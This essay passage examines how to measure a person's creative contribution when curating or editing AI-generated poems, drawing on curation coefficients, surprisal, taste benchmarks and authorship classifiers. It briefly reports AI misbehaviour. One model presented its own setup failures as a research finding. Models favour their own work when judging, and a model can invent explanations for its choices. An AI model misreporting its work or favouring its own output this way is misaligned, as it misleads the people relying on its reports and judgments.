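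The conditions are at least as useful when applied to the curator. If she asks the model which of the 64 poems is best and prints that one, she fails the first condition. If she reads them herself and decides halfway through that she no longer wants a poem that rhymes, she has changed her own standard. FACE would not distinguish these cases, because it would record one aesthetic measure in each.

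### The case for looking only at results

Ritchie's criteria score only a program's output. He thought that considering its process as well was a mistake, or at least something to put off, for three reasons. People normally judge one another's creativity by results, so judging programs the same way is fair to both. Nobody can observe the underlying process, so it is unreliable evidence. And a new way of working is itself a kind of product that people can judge like any other, so considering process separately risks circular reasoning. He had also noticed that critics sometimes stop calling a program creative once they see how mundane its workings are.

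Colton replied that art lovers do take process into account, and that conceptual art makes little sense otherwise. Jordanous adds the example of musical improvisation, where listeners often care more about the improvising than about the resulting music. She also points to experiments in which people who saw only the product still made assumptions about the process. It's better to tell people about the process than to leave them guessing. Ritchie later conceded that a system's mechanisms can matter in more theoretical research.

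His position works better for judging a program than for dividing credit between two parties, because the finished poem alone can't settle the division. His second reason is also weaker for a curator, because her prompts and the model's drafts are text that somebody could keep. But that text wouldn't include her reasons for her choices unless she had written them down. His third reason might even help her, because if a way of working is a product, then so is her standard for the poem, and a panel could rate how original or sensible that standard was.

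### Reasons and control

Cao asks about the person's intentions and leaves the software's aside. Cao starts from *meaningful human control*, an idea that philosophers developed for automated systems and that has two conditions. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. *Tracing* means that somebody understands what the system can do and their own role in using it, and that others can trace the system's behaviour to that person.

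Cao thinks a generator can satisfy the tracking condition in a minimal way. If someone types "generate a cat in boots" and gets a cat in boots, the picture matches the request, but the system's default style has determined nearly everything else about it. Creative reasons also tend to change during the work, so matching the first prompt isn't enough.

Cao therefore replaces tracking with four conditions. First, the person's reasons can form and change during the work. Second, the person considers those changes and accepts or rejects them, rather than just following the outputs. Third, the changes make a real difference to what happens next. Fourth, the person can refuse the system's default direction and start one it didn't offer. Cao turns these conditions into questions for creators to ask themselves, such as whether someone else typing a similar prompt would get almost the same work, and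 what they would reject even if it were technically impressive.

The chosen poem does worse on these conditions than it did on FACE. The curator sent one prompt and picked from one batch. Her 63 rejections didn't change what the model wrote, because she never asked it for anything else. Only the two lines she rewrote departed from what the model had offered. If she had stopped after 20 poems, told the model why they were wrong and received a different sort of poem, Cao's conditions would count strongly in her favour, even if she then edited nothing.

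One worry is that this favours people who are good at explaining themselves. Cao accepts "something is wrong here" as a reason if the person acts on it consistently and is willing to reflect on it later. Another worry is that nobody's reasons are entirely their own, since teachers, friends and markets shape them. Cao agrees, and asks only that the person be able to question an influence and reject it.

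### What an observer could record

Cao says the framework is not a measuring scale and leaves later studies to work with material such as version histories, patterns of rejection and changes of direction. Some of this would be easy to try on the station poem.

The curator could write down her aims before she opens the model. Suppose she emails the newsletter's editor that she wants no jokes, plain words throughout, and a last line about the passengers instead of the building. Two readers then check all 64 poems against the email. Six have no jokes and end on the passengers, but none uses plain words throughout. She picks one of the six and rewrites its two fanciest lines. Her pick met two of her three aims, which a random pick would have done about one time in 11. The printed poem meets all three, and the third is entirely due to her edit.

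The comparison with the other poems matters because a match is not evidence of a choice if nearly every output would satisfy the aim. Mara, who typed "a four-line get-well verse" for the greeting-card company, got a poem that matched her aim perfectly because she had asked for so little.

Reasons for rejections need a different check, since anybody can write a plausible reason for rejecting a poem after the fact. They can be tested on choices the curator hasn't made yet. She reads the first 32 poems and notes why she rejected each one she turned down, then shortlists four of the other 32 without comment. A second reader gets her notes and shortlists four from the same 32, and a third reader does so without the notes. Suppose the second reader agrees with her on three poems and the third on one, where picking at random would match half a poem on average. The second reader's closer match would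 be some evidence that her notes describe what guided her choices. Four poems provide only weak evidence, so a real study would need many batches. The test would also underrate a curator who chooses well but can't explain why.

### Invented reasons and happy accidents

A statement of intent used to take some effort to write, but a model can now produce one in seconds. Ventura objects to having a second system write the framing from the finished work, because that system is then more like a critic than a maker. A similar problem arises when the curator asks the model that wrote a poem why it ended the poem as it did, since the model can write a sensible explanation from the text alone. One check would be to show the model someone else's poem, tell it that the poem is its own, and ask the same question. If it answers just as confidently, its confidence isn't evidence of how either poem was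 written.

People aren't reliable witnesses to their own intentions either. Jennings cites research in which people gave reasons for preferring one of several identical products. Someone whose taste comes from a mentor is unlikely to say "I like it because he likes it", and will look for features of the work to point to. Cao worries that a creator may see a successful output and claim to have intended it, and so requires that a reason make a difference while the work is still going on. The test on the second 32 poems is one way to apply that requirement, because a reason she made up to fit an old choice will probably fit her next ones less well.

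The curator could get around this by having the model write the notes and do the shortlisting. The notes would then predict the choices very well, but neither would be hers, and a reader couldn't tell this from the notes alone.

Accidents cause the opposite problem, because a strict comparison with the original aim would penalize a curator for noticing something better. Grace and Maher, in *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity*, describe a study of architects who talked aloud as they sketched. The architects kept finding things in their drawings that they hadn't planned, and these discoveries often led them to change the design's goal, which led to more discoveries. Charnley and colleagues likewise distinguish an aim that exists beforehand from one that arises during the making.

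Suppose the real station had two platforms, and one of the 64 poems has passengers waiting on platform three. This is a mistake, but the curator likes the idea of people waiting on a platform that never existed, so she keeps it. If her intention is measured by her email to the editor, she gets no credit for the platform. If she says afterwards that she wanted it all along, nobody should believe her. A later decision that depends on the platform would count. For example, in a longer session she might turn down poems she would have accepted an hour earlier. Here she only rewrote two lines after picking, so an observer would have to check whether either of them leads the reader towards platform three.

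## How much does choosing among outputs add?

Readers of the newsletter see only one poem, so they can't tell how much of its quality comes from the curator's choice. People who build creative programs cause the same problem when they show audiences only their program's best work.

Colton and Wiggins (2012), in *Computational Creativity*, suggested judging such a program partly by its *curation coefficient*, the share of its outputs that somebody thinks fit to show. They gave no formula, but the obvious one is

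c = (outputs fit to show) / (outputs produced).

In Colton and Wiggins's example, the maker of a poetry program decides that only one poem in a thousand is good enough for the public, so c = 0.001. If the maker published an anthology of these poems and made strong claims for the program's creativity, they thought critics could fairly object that the maker had done much of the creative work by choosing the poems, and that the program was at best a muse.

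Suppose the curator would have printed any of eight of the 64 station poems. Her coefficient is 8/64, or 0.125, and if she had read the poems one at a time, she would have needed to read about eight, on average, to find one she could use. A more lenient editor might accept 32 of the same poems, which gives 0.5. The model's output is the same in both cases, so a low coefficient can come from a strict curator as well as a weak generator. It can also come from an odd requirement, since an editor who insisted that the poem mention pigeons might accept only one of the 64 without being a better judge of poetry.

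### The latent heat effect

Colton and Wiggins also expected that if the program, rather than its maker, picked the best poems, independent readers would think the poems worse, even if they thought the program slightly more creative. They named this the *latent heat effect* because a program can take on more of the creative work without its output getting better, at least at first, just as melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer.

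Colton and Wiggins had seen something like this in a project that turned newspaper articles into poems. The first version filled in templates. A later version made its own templates, invented a standard for choosing among its poems and wrote a commentary on them. Colton and Wiggins thought people would find the later version's poems worse. This is their impression of a single project, and they give no ratings to support it.

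If quality does drop when the person no longer chooses among outputs, the size of the drop is useful for dividing credit because it estimates how much the choosing had been adding.

### Six bits

Surprisal gives one such number. If each of the 64 poems is equally likely to be her pick, the pick has a probability of 1/64 and a surprisal of log₂ 64 = 6 bits, which is the highest possible average for one pick from 64. That is small compared with the 100 bits by which her prompt lowered the poem's surprisal.

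A random pick from 64 poems also carries six bits, because writing down "number 37" takes the same space however it was chosen. A skilled pick may carry fewer. If one poem is so clearly the best that an observer gives the curator a 1/2 chance of picking it, picking it carries one bit. Bits therefore measure how much a pick narrows the options, not how good the pick is.

### The best of 64

We can measure how much judgment adds by assuming that the quality of the 64 poems, as the newsletter's readers see it, follows a bell curve. We score each poem by how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average. A random pick gains nothing on average, while a perfect judge gains the score of the best poem. If F(x) is the probability that one poem scores below x, the probability that all 64 do is F(x)⁶⁴. That equals 1/2 when F(x) is about 0.989, which puts x at 2.3. So half the time the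 best poem is more than 2.3 standard deviations above the average. The perfect judge's mean gain is slightly higher, at 2.34.

Real curators don't agree perfectly with their readers. Let *r* be the correlation between the curator's ratings and the readers', where 1 means the two always move together and 0 means they are unrelated. On average, readers will rate a poem only *r* times as far above the mean as she does, measured in standard deviations. Her favourite of the 64 will therefore beat the average poem by about 2.34 × *r* standard deviations in the readers' ratings, or 1.17 if *r* is 0.5.

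| Poems read | Bits to record the pick | Average gain, perfect judge | Average gain, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 6 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Every doubling of the batch adds one bit, but each adds less quality than the one before. The first eight poems provide about 60% of the gain available from 64. Judgment also matters more here than the number of poems read, because a perfect judge who reads eight poems gains more than a curator with *r* = 0.5 who reads all 64.

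The same arithmetic applies to the eight poems that the curator thought fit to print. If her judgment were perfect, rejecting the other 56 and printing one of the eight at random would gain about 1.6 standard deviations in quality. Picking the best of the eight would add about 0.7. Each step takes three bits, but the first improves quality more than twice as much. It is probably also the less personal step, since most editors would reject many of the same poems.

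### Luck and variety

The panel rated ten of the station poems at an average value of 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.21, and rated the curator's pick at 0.8. If those ten are typical of the 64, her choice added 0.27 over the average for a random pick. Rewriting the two lines then added 0.1, so by this measure she contributed more by choosing than by writing. Separating her judgment from luck would require averaging over many picks.

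But a random pick from those ten would have done as well one time in five, so this one poem can't show that she has any skill. A year of monthly picks, each from a new batch of 64 poems, could. Over those 12 picks, a random picker would nearly always average within 0.6 standard deviations of zero, while a curator with *r* = 0.5 would average about 1.17.

The gain also depends on how different the poems are from one another. In the panel's units, it is

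gain = *r* × *m* × *s*,

where *m* is the perfect judge's gain for a batch of that size (2.34 for 64 poems) and *s* is the standard deviation of quality within the batch. With *s* at 0.21, a curator with *r* = 0.5 adds about 0.25. If the model had written 64 poems of nearly equal quality, with *s* at 0.05, she would have added about 0.06 for the same reading and the same judgment.

Repetition also reduces the gain from choosing. If the 64 poems were eight poems with seven near-copies of each, a perfect judge would gain 1.42 standard deviations instead of 2.34. At a temperature of zero, if server load introduced no variation, all 64 would be identical and choosing would gain nothing, though recording which one the curator picked would still take six bits.

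So the size of the curator's contribution depends partly on the generator, and a better generator may leave her less to do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work. The group dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. The curation coefficient for that task is above a half, so choosing among ten such charts would add little.

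A single quality score can also miss what a curator is looking for. Colton and Wiggins note that people who evolve pictures or designs by computer have often been more interested in the second-best tenth of results than in the top tenth, because the lower-scoring ones were interesting in less predictable ways. A curator with that taste would look like a poor judge in the table above.

### People's picks against unpicked output

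Early experiments on poems suggest that *r* is well above zero when people choose for others. When Köbis and Mossink picked GPT-2's poems themselves instead of sampling them at random, the judges' advantage over guessing fell by about three quarters.

Hitsuwari and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with haiku, which 385 people rated. Haiku that a person had picked from a model's output scored highest for beauty, while unpicked ones scored about the same as haiku by human poets.

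Both experiments are old by the standards of current models. Researchers have since largely moved from poems to research ideas and office tasks, and they now study whether a model could do the choosing itself.

### Can models choose as well as people?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to the curator's job. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers held strong views, and a model passes a pair if it prefers the proposal they preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

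These percentages can be converted into correlations if quality and ratings both follow bell curves. A judge with correlation *r* then ranks a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, so 77% agreement corresponds to an *r* of about 0.75, and 60% to about 0.31. If those figures held for 64 poems, a person's pick would be 1.76 standard deviations better than the average poem, and the model's pick 0.72 better. Letting the model choose instead of a person would therefore reduce the gain by about one standard deviation.

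That estimate is rough. Pairs that drew strong views are probably easier to judge, so both correlations would be lower on an ordinary batch. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times in twenty, and Fable 5's score is near the edge of that range. The test also counts the human researchers' preference as the right choice, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks when it disagreed with them.

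Epoch AI's tests suggest the same. Hong and colleagues found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI sets for its employees' work, and did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that need judgment. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, it included too much information, whereas a staff designer produced a simple chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could return no answer, then presented those failures as a main finding about the models it was testing. In both cases the model kept material that a person would have rejected.

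In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none of the six met the standard for employees. A model may also judge badly when its own work is among the options. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce a model's bias towards its own work and can increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

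This bias would do little harm if the model were only ranking its 64 station poems, since it wrote all of them. It would matter once the curator had rewritten her two lines, because a model choosing between its own version and hers might well keep its own, even if readers preferred hers.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides evidence for the other side. It measured how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A separate model wrote all the code so that the scores would reflect judgment rather than programming skill. The score was based on computing efficiency, so a researcher who matched an expert's result with half the computing would score twice as high. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best attempt on each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), and the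 leading models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

In *TasteVal* the model sees the result of each experiment, so it can recognize a bad choice and make a different one. A model choosing among poems gets no such feedback. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. Models seem to choose better when outside feedback corrects them than when the standard is other people's sense of what matters. None of these studies involved poetry. A direct test would be easy to run, since a person and a model could each pick from the same 64 poems and readers could compare the picks without knowing whose they were.

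### What a ratio of shown to generated work reveals

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, announced in the summer of 2026, credits the results to an unreleased model and puts the computing cost at roughly $2,000. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Without that number, nobody can calculate a curation coefficient. It would be 1.0 if the ten results came from ten attempts, but 0.01 if they came from a thousand, which on Willison's reading would have cost about $2 million.

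In October OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had given its model for a much larger release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. By that count, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems (372/4,000). Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 gives 18%, which is too high because there were nearly two manuscripts for each problem on which the model made progress.

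That 9% is informative about the model. It shows roughly how often the model got somewhere on a problem of the kind OpenAI gave it, which the ten results in the summer did not. It is much less informative about anyone's contribution as a curator, for three reasons:

- The count is of problems and not of attempts, and the model may have made several attempts at each one.
- A wrong proof is wrong whoever reads it, so a program that checks proofs could do most of the rejecting. Recording which 372 of the 4,000 problems made it into the release would take about 1,800 bits, and it's possible that none of them came from a person's taste.
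- Somebody had to choose the 4,000 problems. A list of problems that mathematicians care about, or that a model is likely to solve, could owe a lot to human judgment, and the ratio ignores that judgment completely.

The ratio can also change after publication. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error spoiled the argument in one manuscript, and that two others depended on it. The company had therefore misjudged three manuscripts as "fit to show" when it released them.

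Checking the proofs also doesn't show which results are important. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the mathematicians advising OpenAI, who described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". If people now read the 372 groups of results and decide which ones open up new areas of mathematics, they will be doing something much closer to what the curator did with her poems.

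### Taste and making

Whether good choosing earns creative credit is a separate question from how much it improves the result. A photographer may take 300 pictures of a closed station and exhibit one. She built neither the station nor the camera, but people still credit her with the picture, so choosing seems to be a legitimate form of creation.

The comparison overstates the curator's contribution, though. The photographer also decided where to stand and when to press the shutter for each of the 300 pictures, while the curator typed one prompt and did nothing to make poem 37 different from poem 38. She is more like a picture editor who chooses one of the photographer's pictures for the front page. Picture editing is skilled, paid work, but newspapers credit the picture to the photographer.

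Found objects better support the curator's claim to credit. In 1917 the artist Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal to an exhibition as a work of art titled *Fountain*, under the name R. Mutt. Duchamp argued that whether Mutt had made it by hand "has no importance. He CHOSE it." *Using Metrics of Curation to Evaluate Information-Based Ideation* (Kerne, Webb and colleagues, 2014) treats this as the origin of a technique that people now use online when they collect, label and present things that others made. The new setting gives the unchanged object a new meaning.

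The curator did a little of this too. The model wrote a poem about a station, and by printing it in that newsletter she made it a poem about the station her readers had lost. But Duchamp's choice was much less constrained than hers. He wasn't choosing from a fixed set, as she was with her 64 outputs, so we can't say how many bits his choice carried.

Masley takes the opposing view as a curator, comparing making AI images to putting together a playlist. Masley felt creative when using the images to express a particular taste, but felt no artistic responsibility for the images themselves. Readers wrote in to say how closely their tastes matched Masley's, which was a response to the choice of images. Masley also mentions the critic Piero Scaruffi's view that most creation is imitation and serves as raw material for curators, but finds it a little extreme.

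On the playlist view, the curator of the station poem deserves credit for her taste but not for the 84 words she left unchanged. I think this is mostly right for a single poem. It works less well for a collection, because a playlist's maker does create the order of the songs and the contrasts between them.

Kerne and colleagues tried to measure exactly that. In their experiments, people collected images and pieces of text from the web on a topic and arranged them on a page. Some of the scores come from counting:

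- *fluency*, how many items the person collected
- *flexibility*, how many different sources and kinds of source they came from
- *novelty*, which is higher when fewer of the other participants chose the same item

Raters then score the whole arrangement from 0 to 3 on four qualities, including relevance and *emergence*, or whether the combination expresses an idea that the separate items did not. One participant made a page about stem cell research with 19 images and 10 pieces of text. Its novelty was 0.88 for the images but only 0.16 for the websites, so the participant had found unusual images on common websites. The page scored 2.5 for emergence because it connected illness, treatment and health through the theme of love.

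A measure of curation should not credit the participant for making the pictures, and none of these scores does. But the novelty score, like counting bits, can reward a random choice. If 20 volunteers each picked one of the 64 station poems, several would choose the same good poems, while someone who picked at random would often get a poem no one else wanted and score well for it. The raters' scores have to make up for that.

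These metrics can measure very little here, because the curator chose one poem from one source and presented it alone. If she had printed six of the 64 poems in order from the first train to the last, raters could have scored the order for emergence. The credit for that would be hers, even though the model wrote every word, unless she had also asked the model for the order.

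## How much of the information in a work came from the person?

The curator wrote her prompt before the model generated the 64 poems, and she chose one afterward. Some researchers have tried to calculate how much of a finished text comes from the prompt. They measure the information in the text in bits and divide the bits that came from the person by the total. The result is the person's share of the information, which may or may not be a fair share of the credit.

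### The share that a prompt explains

Xie and colleagues call the drop in surprisal that the person's input causes the *mutual information*. If I(y) is the surprisal of the text without the input and I(y | x) is its surprisal with it, the human contribution is

φ = (I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y).

For the chosen poem before editing, this gives (400 − 300) / 400 = 25%. If her prompt had made the poem no easier to predict, her share would be 0%. The share can be negative, for example if she asked for a cheerful poem and got a gloomy one that the model was more likely to write with no prompt than with hers.

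In theory, an input can't explain more bits than it contains, so a short prompt can't account for much of a long text. A 20-word prompt at 5 bits a word contains 100 bits, so it can explain at most 25% of a 400-bit poem and 2.5% of a 4,000-bit story. When Xie and colleagues had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, write news articles and other texts of different lengths from the same titles, the input's share fell as the texts got longer. A higher temperature also lowered the share, because the output depended less on the input. So a curator who turned up the temperature to get a stranger batch of poems would lower her own measured share.

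To test the formula, Xie and colleagues needed texts for which they knew roughly how much a person had supplied. They collected 2,000 each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems, and reduced each text to a summary, a title and, except for the poems, a subject of a few words. The poems averaged 208 words, their summaries 48 and their titles fewer than four. Six models then polished the full texts or wrote new ones from the summary, title or subject alone. Scores for the other kinds of text followed the same order as those for the news articles, with polishing highest and writing from a subject lowest. In logs of real conversations with ChatGPT, one editing request scored 92.86% and one creative-writing request 16.14%.

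The researchers also showed three annotators 1,500 pairs of texts, each with the input that had produced it, and asked which text in each pair had the larger human contribution. The majority answer matched the formula for 95.93% of the pairs. High agreement was easier to reach because the researchers had only included pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which removed the close calls. The instructions also defined human contribution as the ratio of the information in the input to the information in the output. The annotators therefore confirmed that the formula fits its own definition, but the study didn't test whether that definition matches what people normally mean by a contribution.

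The two attacks that the formula withstood each added an instruction to the prompt. One told the model to use words it rarely chooses, and the other told it to mimic human writing. They probably failed because odd words raise the surprisal both with and without the prompt. If the chosen poem's surprisal rose to 480 bits without the prompt and 360 with it, the share would still be 25%.

### Whose text was in the prompt?

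The formula counts everything in the input as the person's. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) tests this assumption and finds that the same articles average 85% human if the evaluator sees the full prompt but 15% if the evaluator sees only what the user typed. The difference comes from pasted text, which may not be the user's own.

*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* also shows that if a model could have written the recorded prompt, any estimate that uses only the transcript must, in the worst case, be off by at least half the contribution at stake. For the chosen poem, the curator's share is 25% if she wrote her prompt and zero if she had another model write it. The transcript is the same in both cases, so the estimate must be too. An estimate of 25% or zero could be off by 25 points, while the safest estimate, 12.5%, is off by 12.5 points in both cases.

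When the prompt is unavailable, Xie and colleagues use a second formula to estimate the smallest share of the information that the person must have supplied. They assume that any prompt that led to the text would have made it fairly predictable, so they cap the surprisal per token that remains given the prompt. For Llama 3 the cap is 0.5496, the average for the model's answers to 2,500 real prompts plus one standard deviation. The formula multiplies the cap by the number of tokens, subtracts the result from the text's total surprisal, and divides the difference by that total. It agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs.

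The chosen poem's 100 words would be about 130 tokens. If the ceiling uses natural logarithms, it equals about 0.79 bits per token, or 103 bits for the poem. The minimum human contribution is then (400 − 103) / 400, or about 74%. But the curator's actual prompt explains only 25% of the poem, so the supposed minimum is three times too high. The poem's figures are invented, but the same error could occur with any text that is less predictable than an ordinary chatbot answer, as many poems probably are.

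The second formula is much better at recognising machine-written text. On four sets of human and machine texts, it gave a randomly chosen human text a higher score than a randomly chosen machine text between 96% and 99% of the time. Good detection isn't enough for a curator who used a model, because she needs to know how much of the text is hers.

### Changes made after the model has finished

The main formula also fails to credit editing, because it compares the text only with the prompt and counts everything the prompt doesn't explain as the model's. Suppose the curator's two new lines use plain words with 3 bits of surprisal each, or 48 bits for the 16 words. The other 84 words have 336 bits, of which her prompt explains 84. If her prompt doesn't make the new lines any easier to predict, her share falls from 25% to 84 / 384, or 22%, even though she has rewritten a sixth of the poem's lines.

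One repair is to count every bit in the lines she typed as hers, along with the bits that her prompt explains in the rest. Her share then depends on how unusual her words are:

| The two new lines | Bits per word | Bits in the poem | Bits counted as hers | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 3 | 384 | 132 | 34% |
| Ornate words | 6 | 432 | 180 | 42% |
| Words picked at random from a list of 16,384 | 14 | 560 | 308 | 55% |

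She rewrote the lines to make them plainer, and her share is the lowest of the three. If she had filled the same two lines with random words, her share would be more than half the poem. False details score well for the same reason. A line in which the last train leaves for Vienna is probably more surprising than one that names the next town, and the bit count doesn't measure which is true.

The formula also leaves out how she chose the poem. Adding the six bits it takes to record her pick would raise her share only from 25% to 26.5%. Suppose another of the 64 poems sticks closely to her prompt and uses the most familiar phrases, so that it has 360 bits of surprisal without the prompt and 240 with it. Printing that poem would give her a share of 33%. She would therefore get a higher share by taking the most predictable poem than by reading all 64 to find an unusual one.

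### What the model could have written anyway

Xie and colleagues compare the prompt with no input, which overstates the curator's contribution because even a basic request for a poem about a closed station tells the model a lot. Suppose the request "a 12-line poem about a closed railway station" reduces the poem's surprisal from 400 bits to 310, and the rest of the curator's prompt reduces it to 300. Then 90 of the 100 bits came from the task, which any newsletter editor could have set. The other ten, about 3% of the 310 bits left after the basic request, came from what was particular to her.

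Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, object to the empty comparison for this reason and replace it with a *replacement-level baseline*, which is what the model would produce from the bare task description alone. They took the idea from baseball, where a statistic called Value Over Replacement Player compares a player with the kind of player any team could sign cheaply. Their method needs the finished document and a description of the task, but no record of the prompt. For a news article, the task description is the headline. The steps are:

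1. Have the model write an article from the headline alone. This is the baseline.
2. Have the model list the facts in the real article and in the baseline, aiming for the same number from each. Each fact has a subject, a verb and an object, plus any number, date or quotation.
3. Have the model rebuild each article several times from the headline and its list of facts, at about the original length.
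4. Measure the average surprisal per token of every rebuilt article for a model that has seen only the headline.
5. Use a statistical test to check whether the rebuilt versions of the real article are more surprising than the rebuilt versions of the baseline. If they are, remove about a tenth of the original facts from each list and go back to step 3.
6. Stop when the test no longer finds a difference. The score is the fraction of the facts removed by then.

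The method measures the surprisal only of the model's own rewritings, not of the article's original wording, so a writer shouldn't gain or lose much because her prose sounds human or mechanical. In the more careful version, the model tries removing each fact in turn and drops the one whose absence makes the rebuilt article most predictable.

An article in the test set about the arrest of six military and police officials in Venezuela scored 0.7. In one run, the model extracted ten facts from it. The model first removed Michelle Bachelet's call for President Maduro to release people arrested for protesting peacefully, and soon after removed the names of arrested men and the places where police had seized them. It kept the arrest of the six officials, Maduro's denial that he held political prisoners, and his accusation that the opposition was fomenting violence. A model could probably have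 guessed those three from the headline.

That was also the median for 100 human-written news articles. Articles that the model had written from the same headlines had a median of 0.0. Sharma and colleagues then changed the wording of the human articles without changing the content. They also tested machine-written articles that the evaluating model hadn't written in its usual style. Scoring each set as a group, they got these results:

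| Set of articles | Score |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.0 |
| Human articles reduced to bullet points and rewritten by the model | 1.0 |
| Human articles translated into German and back | 1.0 |
| Human articles translated into Korean and back | 0.9 |
| Model-written articles paraphrased by a "humanizer", a tool for evading AI detectors | 0.6 |
| Articles written by Qwen, a different model | 0.5 |

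The translation results are good news for people who think in one language and publish in another. The last two rows are a problem, because people contributed only a headline to those articles. Some of the humanizer's style survived the extraction of facts. As the researchers made the extraction stricter, the gap between the humanized articles and the baseline shrank by 72%, while the gap between the humanized and human articles hardly changed. Articles by another model may also contain facts that the evaluating model wouldn't have thought of.

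The score also depends on the order in which the method removes the facts. Removing them from the end of the list, which is quicker, gave the Venezuela article 1.0 instead of 0.7. Across the human articles, the rankings from the two orders had a correlation of only 0.265, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The number of rebuilt articles matters too, because a statistical test with more data can detect smaller differences. A publisher who paid for more computing could therefore get a higher score for the same article.

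Sharma and colleagues use "value" to mean how hard the content would be for the model to produce from the task description, not its merit. School essays scored lower than news articles, which the researchers attribute to students using fewer little-known facts. A student who argues well from common knowledge would therefore score badly. A reporter who invented an arrest would score as high as one who uncovered a real one.

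Sharma and colleagues tested the method on news, peer reviews and school essays, not on poems. The chosen poem would probably score close to zero, because its content came from a short prompt that contained little more than the task. The curator's edit wouldn't raise the score, because she changed the style of two lines and the method deliberately removes style. Sharma and colleagues say that deciding what to extract means deciding what counts as a contribution. A version for poetry might extract images, rhymes or the poem's turn, but somebody would have to justify each choice.

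Their method handles pasted text better in some cases. If a curator presents a model's poem as her own draft, the formula of Xie and colleagues wrongly credits her for it. The comparison with a baseline would give her almost no credit, because the model could have written such a poem from the task description alone. But if she pasted in an obscure Victorian poem, she would get a high score for someone else's work, because the content would be far from anything the model would write.

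### Recognising whose ideas they are

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise ideas that came from a model. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who said that of course he had used AI. The editor defended the piece because it expressed Druckenmiller's own argument. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi et al., 2026) points out that ordinary AI detectors can't test this defence, because they estimate who wrote the words. Its classifier gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas were AI-generated, though the paper stresses that this is a prediction, not evidence of how Druckenmiller worked.

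They trained the classifier on a million web documents. A model reduced each document to an outline of what each part does and contains, then paraphrased the outline to remove the original wording. The labels, human or AI, came from Pangram, a commercial detector that analyzes prose. With the wording gone, the classifier could match those labels only by finding differences in the ideas.

In the main test, models wrote documents from plans taken from human writing. When the prompt gave only the topic, the classifier flagged 94.9% of the documents as containing AI ideas. The rate was 78.9% when the prompt gave the theme and the order of the parts, 23.6% when it also included the content of each part, and 6.8% when it gave the full human outline. So the order alone did little to make the ideas look human. When the plans came from a model, the classifier flagged more than 96% of the documents,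 however detailed the plan was. This helps with the pasting problem, because a curator who passed off a model's detailed plan as her own would probably fail the test.

Rajendhran and colleagues also tested the opposite arrangement, in which 17 computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories by hand from outlines of AI-written stories, without seeing the full stories. The classifier flagged 34 of the 50 as AI, while Pangram flagged four. The stories that the classifier labeled human generally followed the outline but added events or details about the fictional world. The test counts these labels as errors, but the writers had contributed ideas of their own.

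The classifier can't measure what share of a work came from the person, because it sorts documents into two groups. Peer reviews that a model had written from a person's notes received an average AI probability of 68.5%, compared with 77.1% for reviews written entirely by a model and 4.1% for human reviews that a model had polished. These figures express the classifier's confidence, not the share of ideas that came from the model. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to a share by labelling the sentences of peer reviews as containing a human, hybrid or AI insight. Counting the labels would give proportions, but a sentence with a brilliant objection would count the same as a sentence about a typing error.

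The classifier is also poorly suited to the chosen poem because it was trained only on documents of at least 500 words and is weaker on shorter texts. It becomes outdated quickly too, detecting 97% of stories from older models but only 51% to 79% from four models released after the researchers had collected their data.

### What remains after the machine has answered

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, approached the question from engineering. They wanted to know how far an operator is responsible for what an automated system does, and their main example is a weapon that identifies targets and leaves the final decision to a person. Let Z be the outcome and Y the machine's classification. In their notation, H(Z) is the *entropy* of the outcome, meaning its average surprisal over many cases, and H(Z | Y) is the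 entropy that remains for someone who knows what the machine said. The person's responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

The operator's responsibility is zero if she always follows the machine, because its classification then determines the outcome, and 100% if the outcome is independent of the classification.

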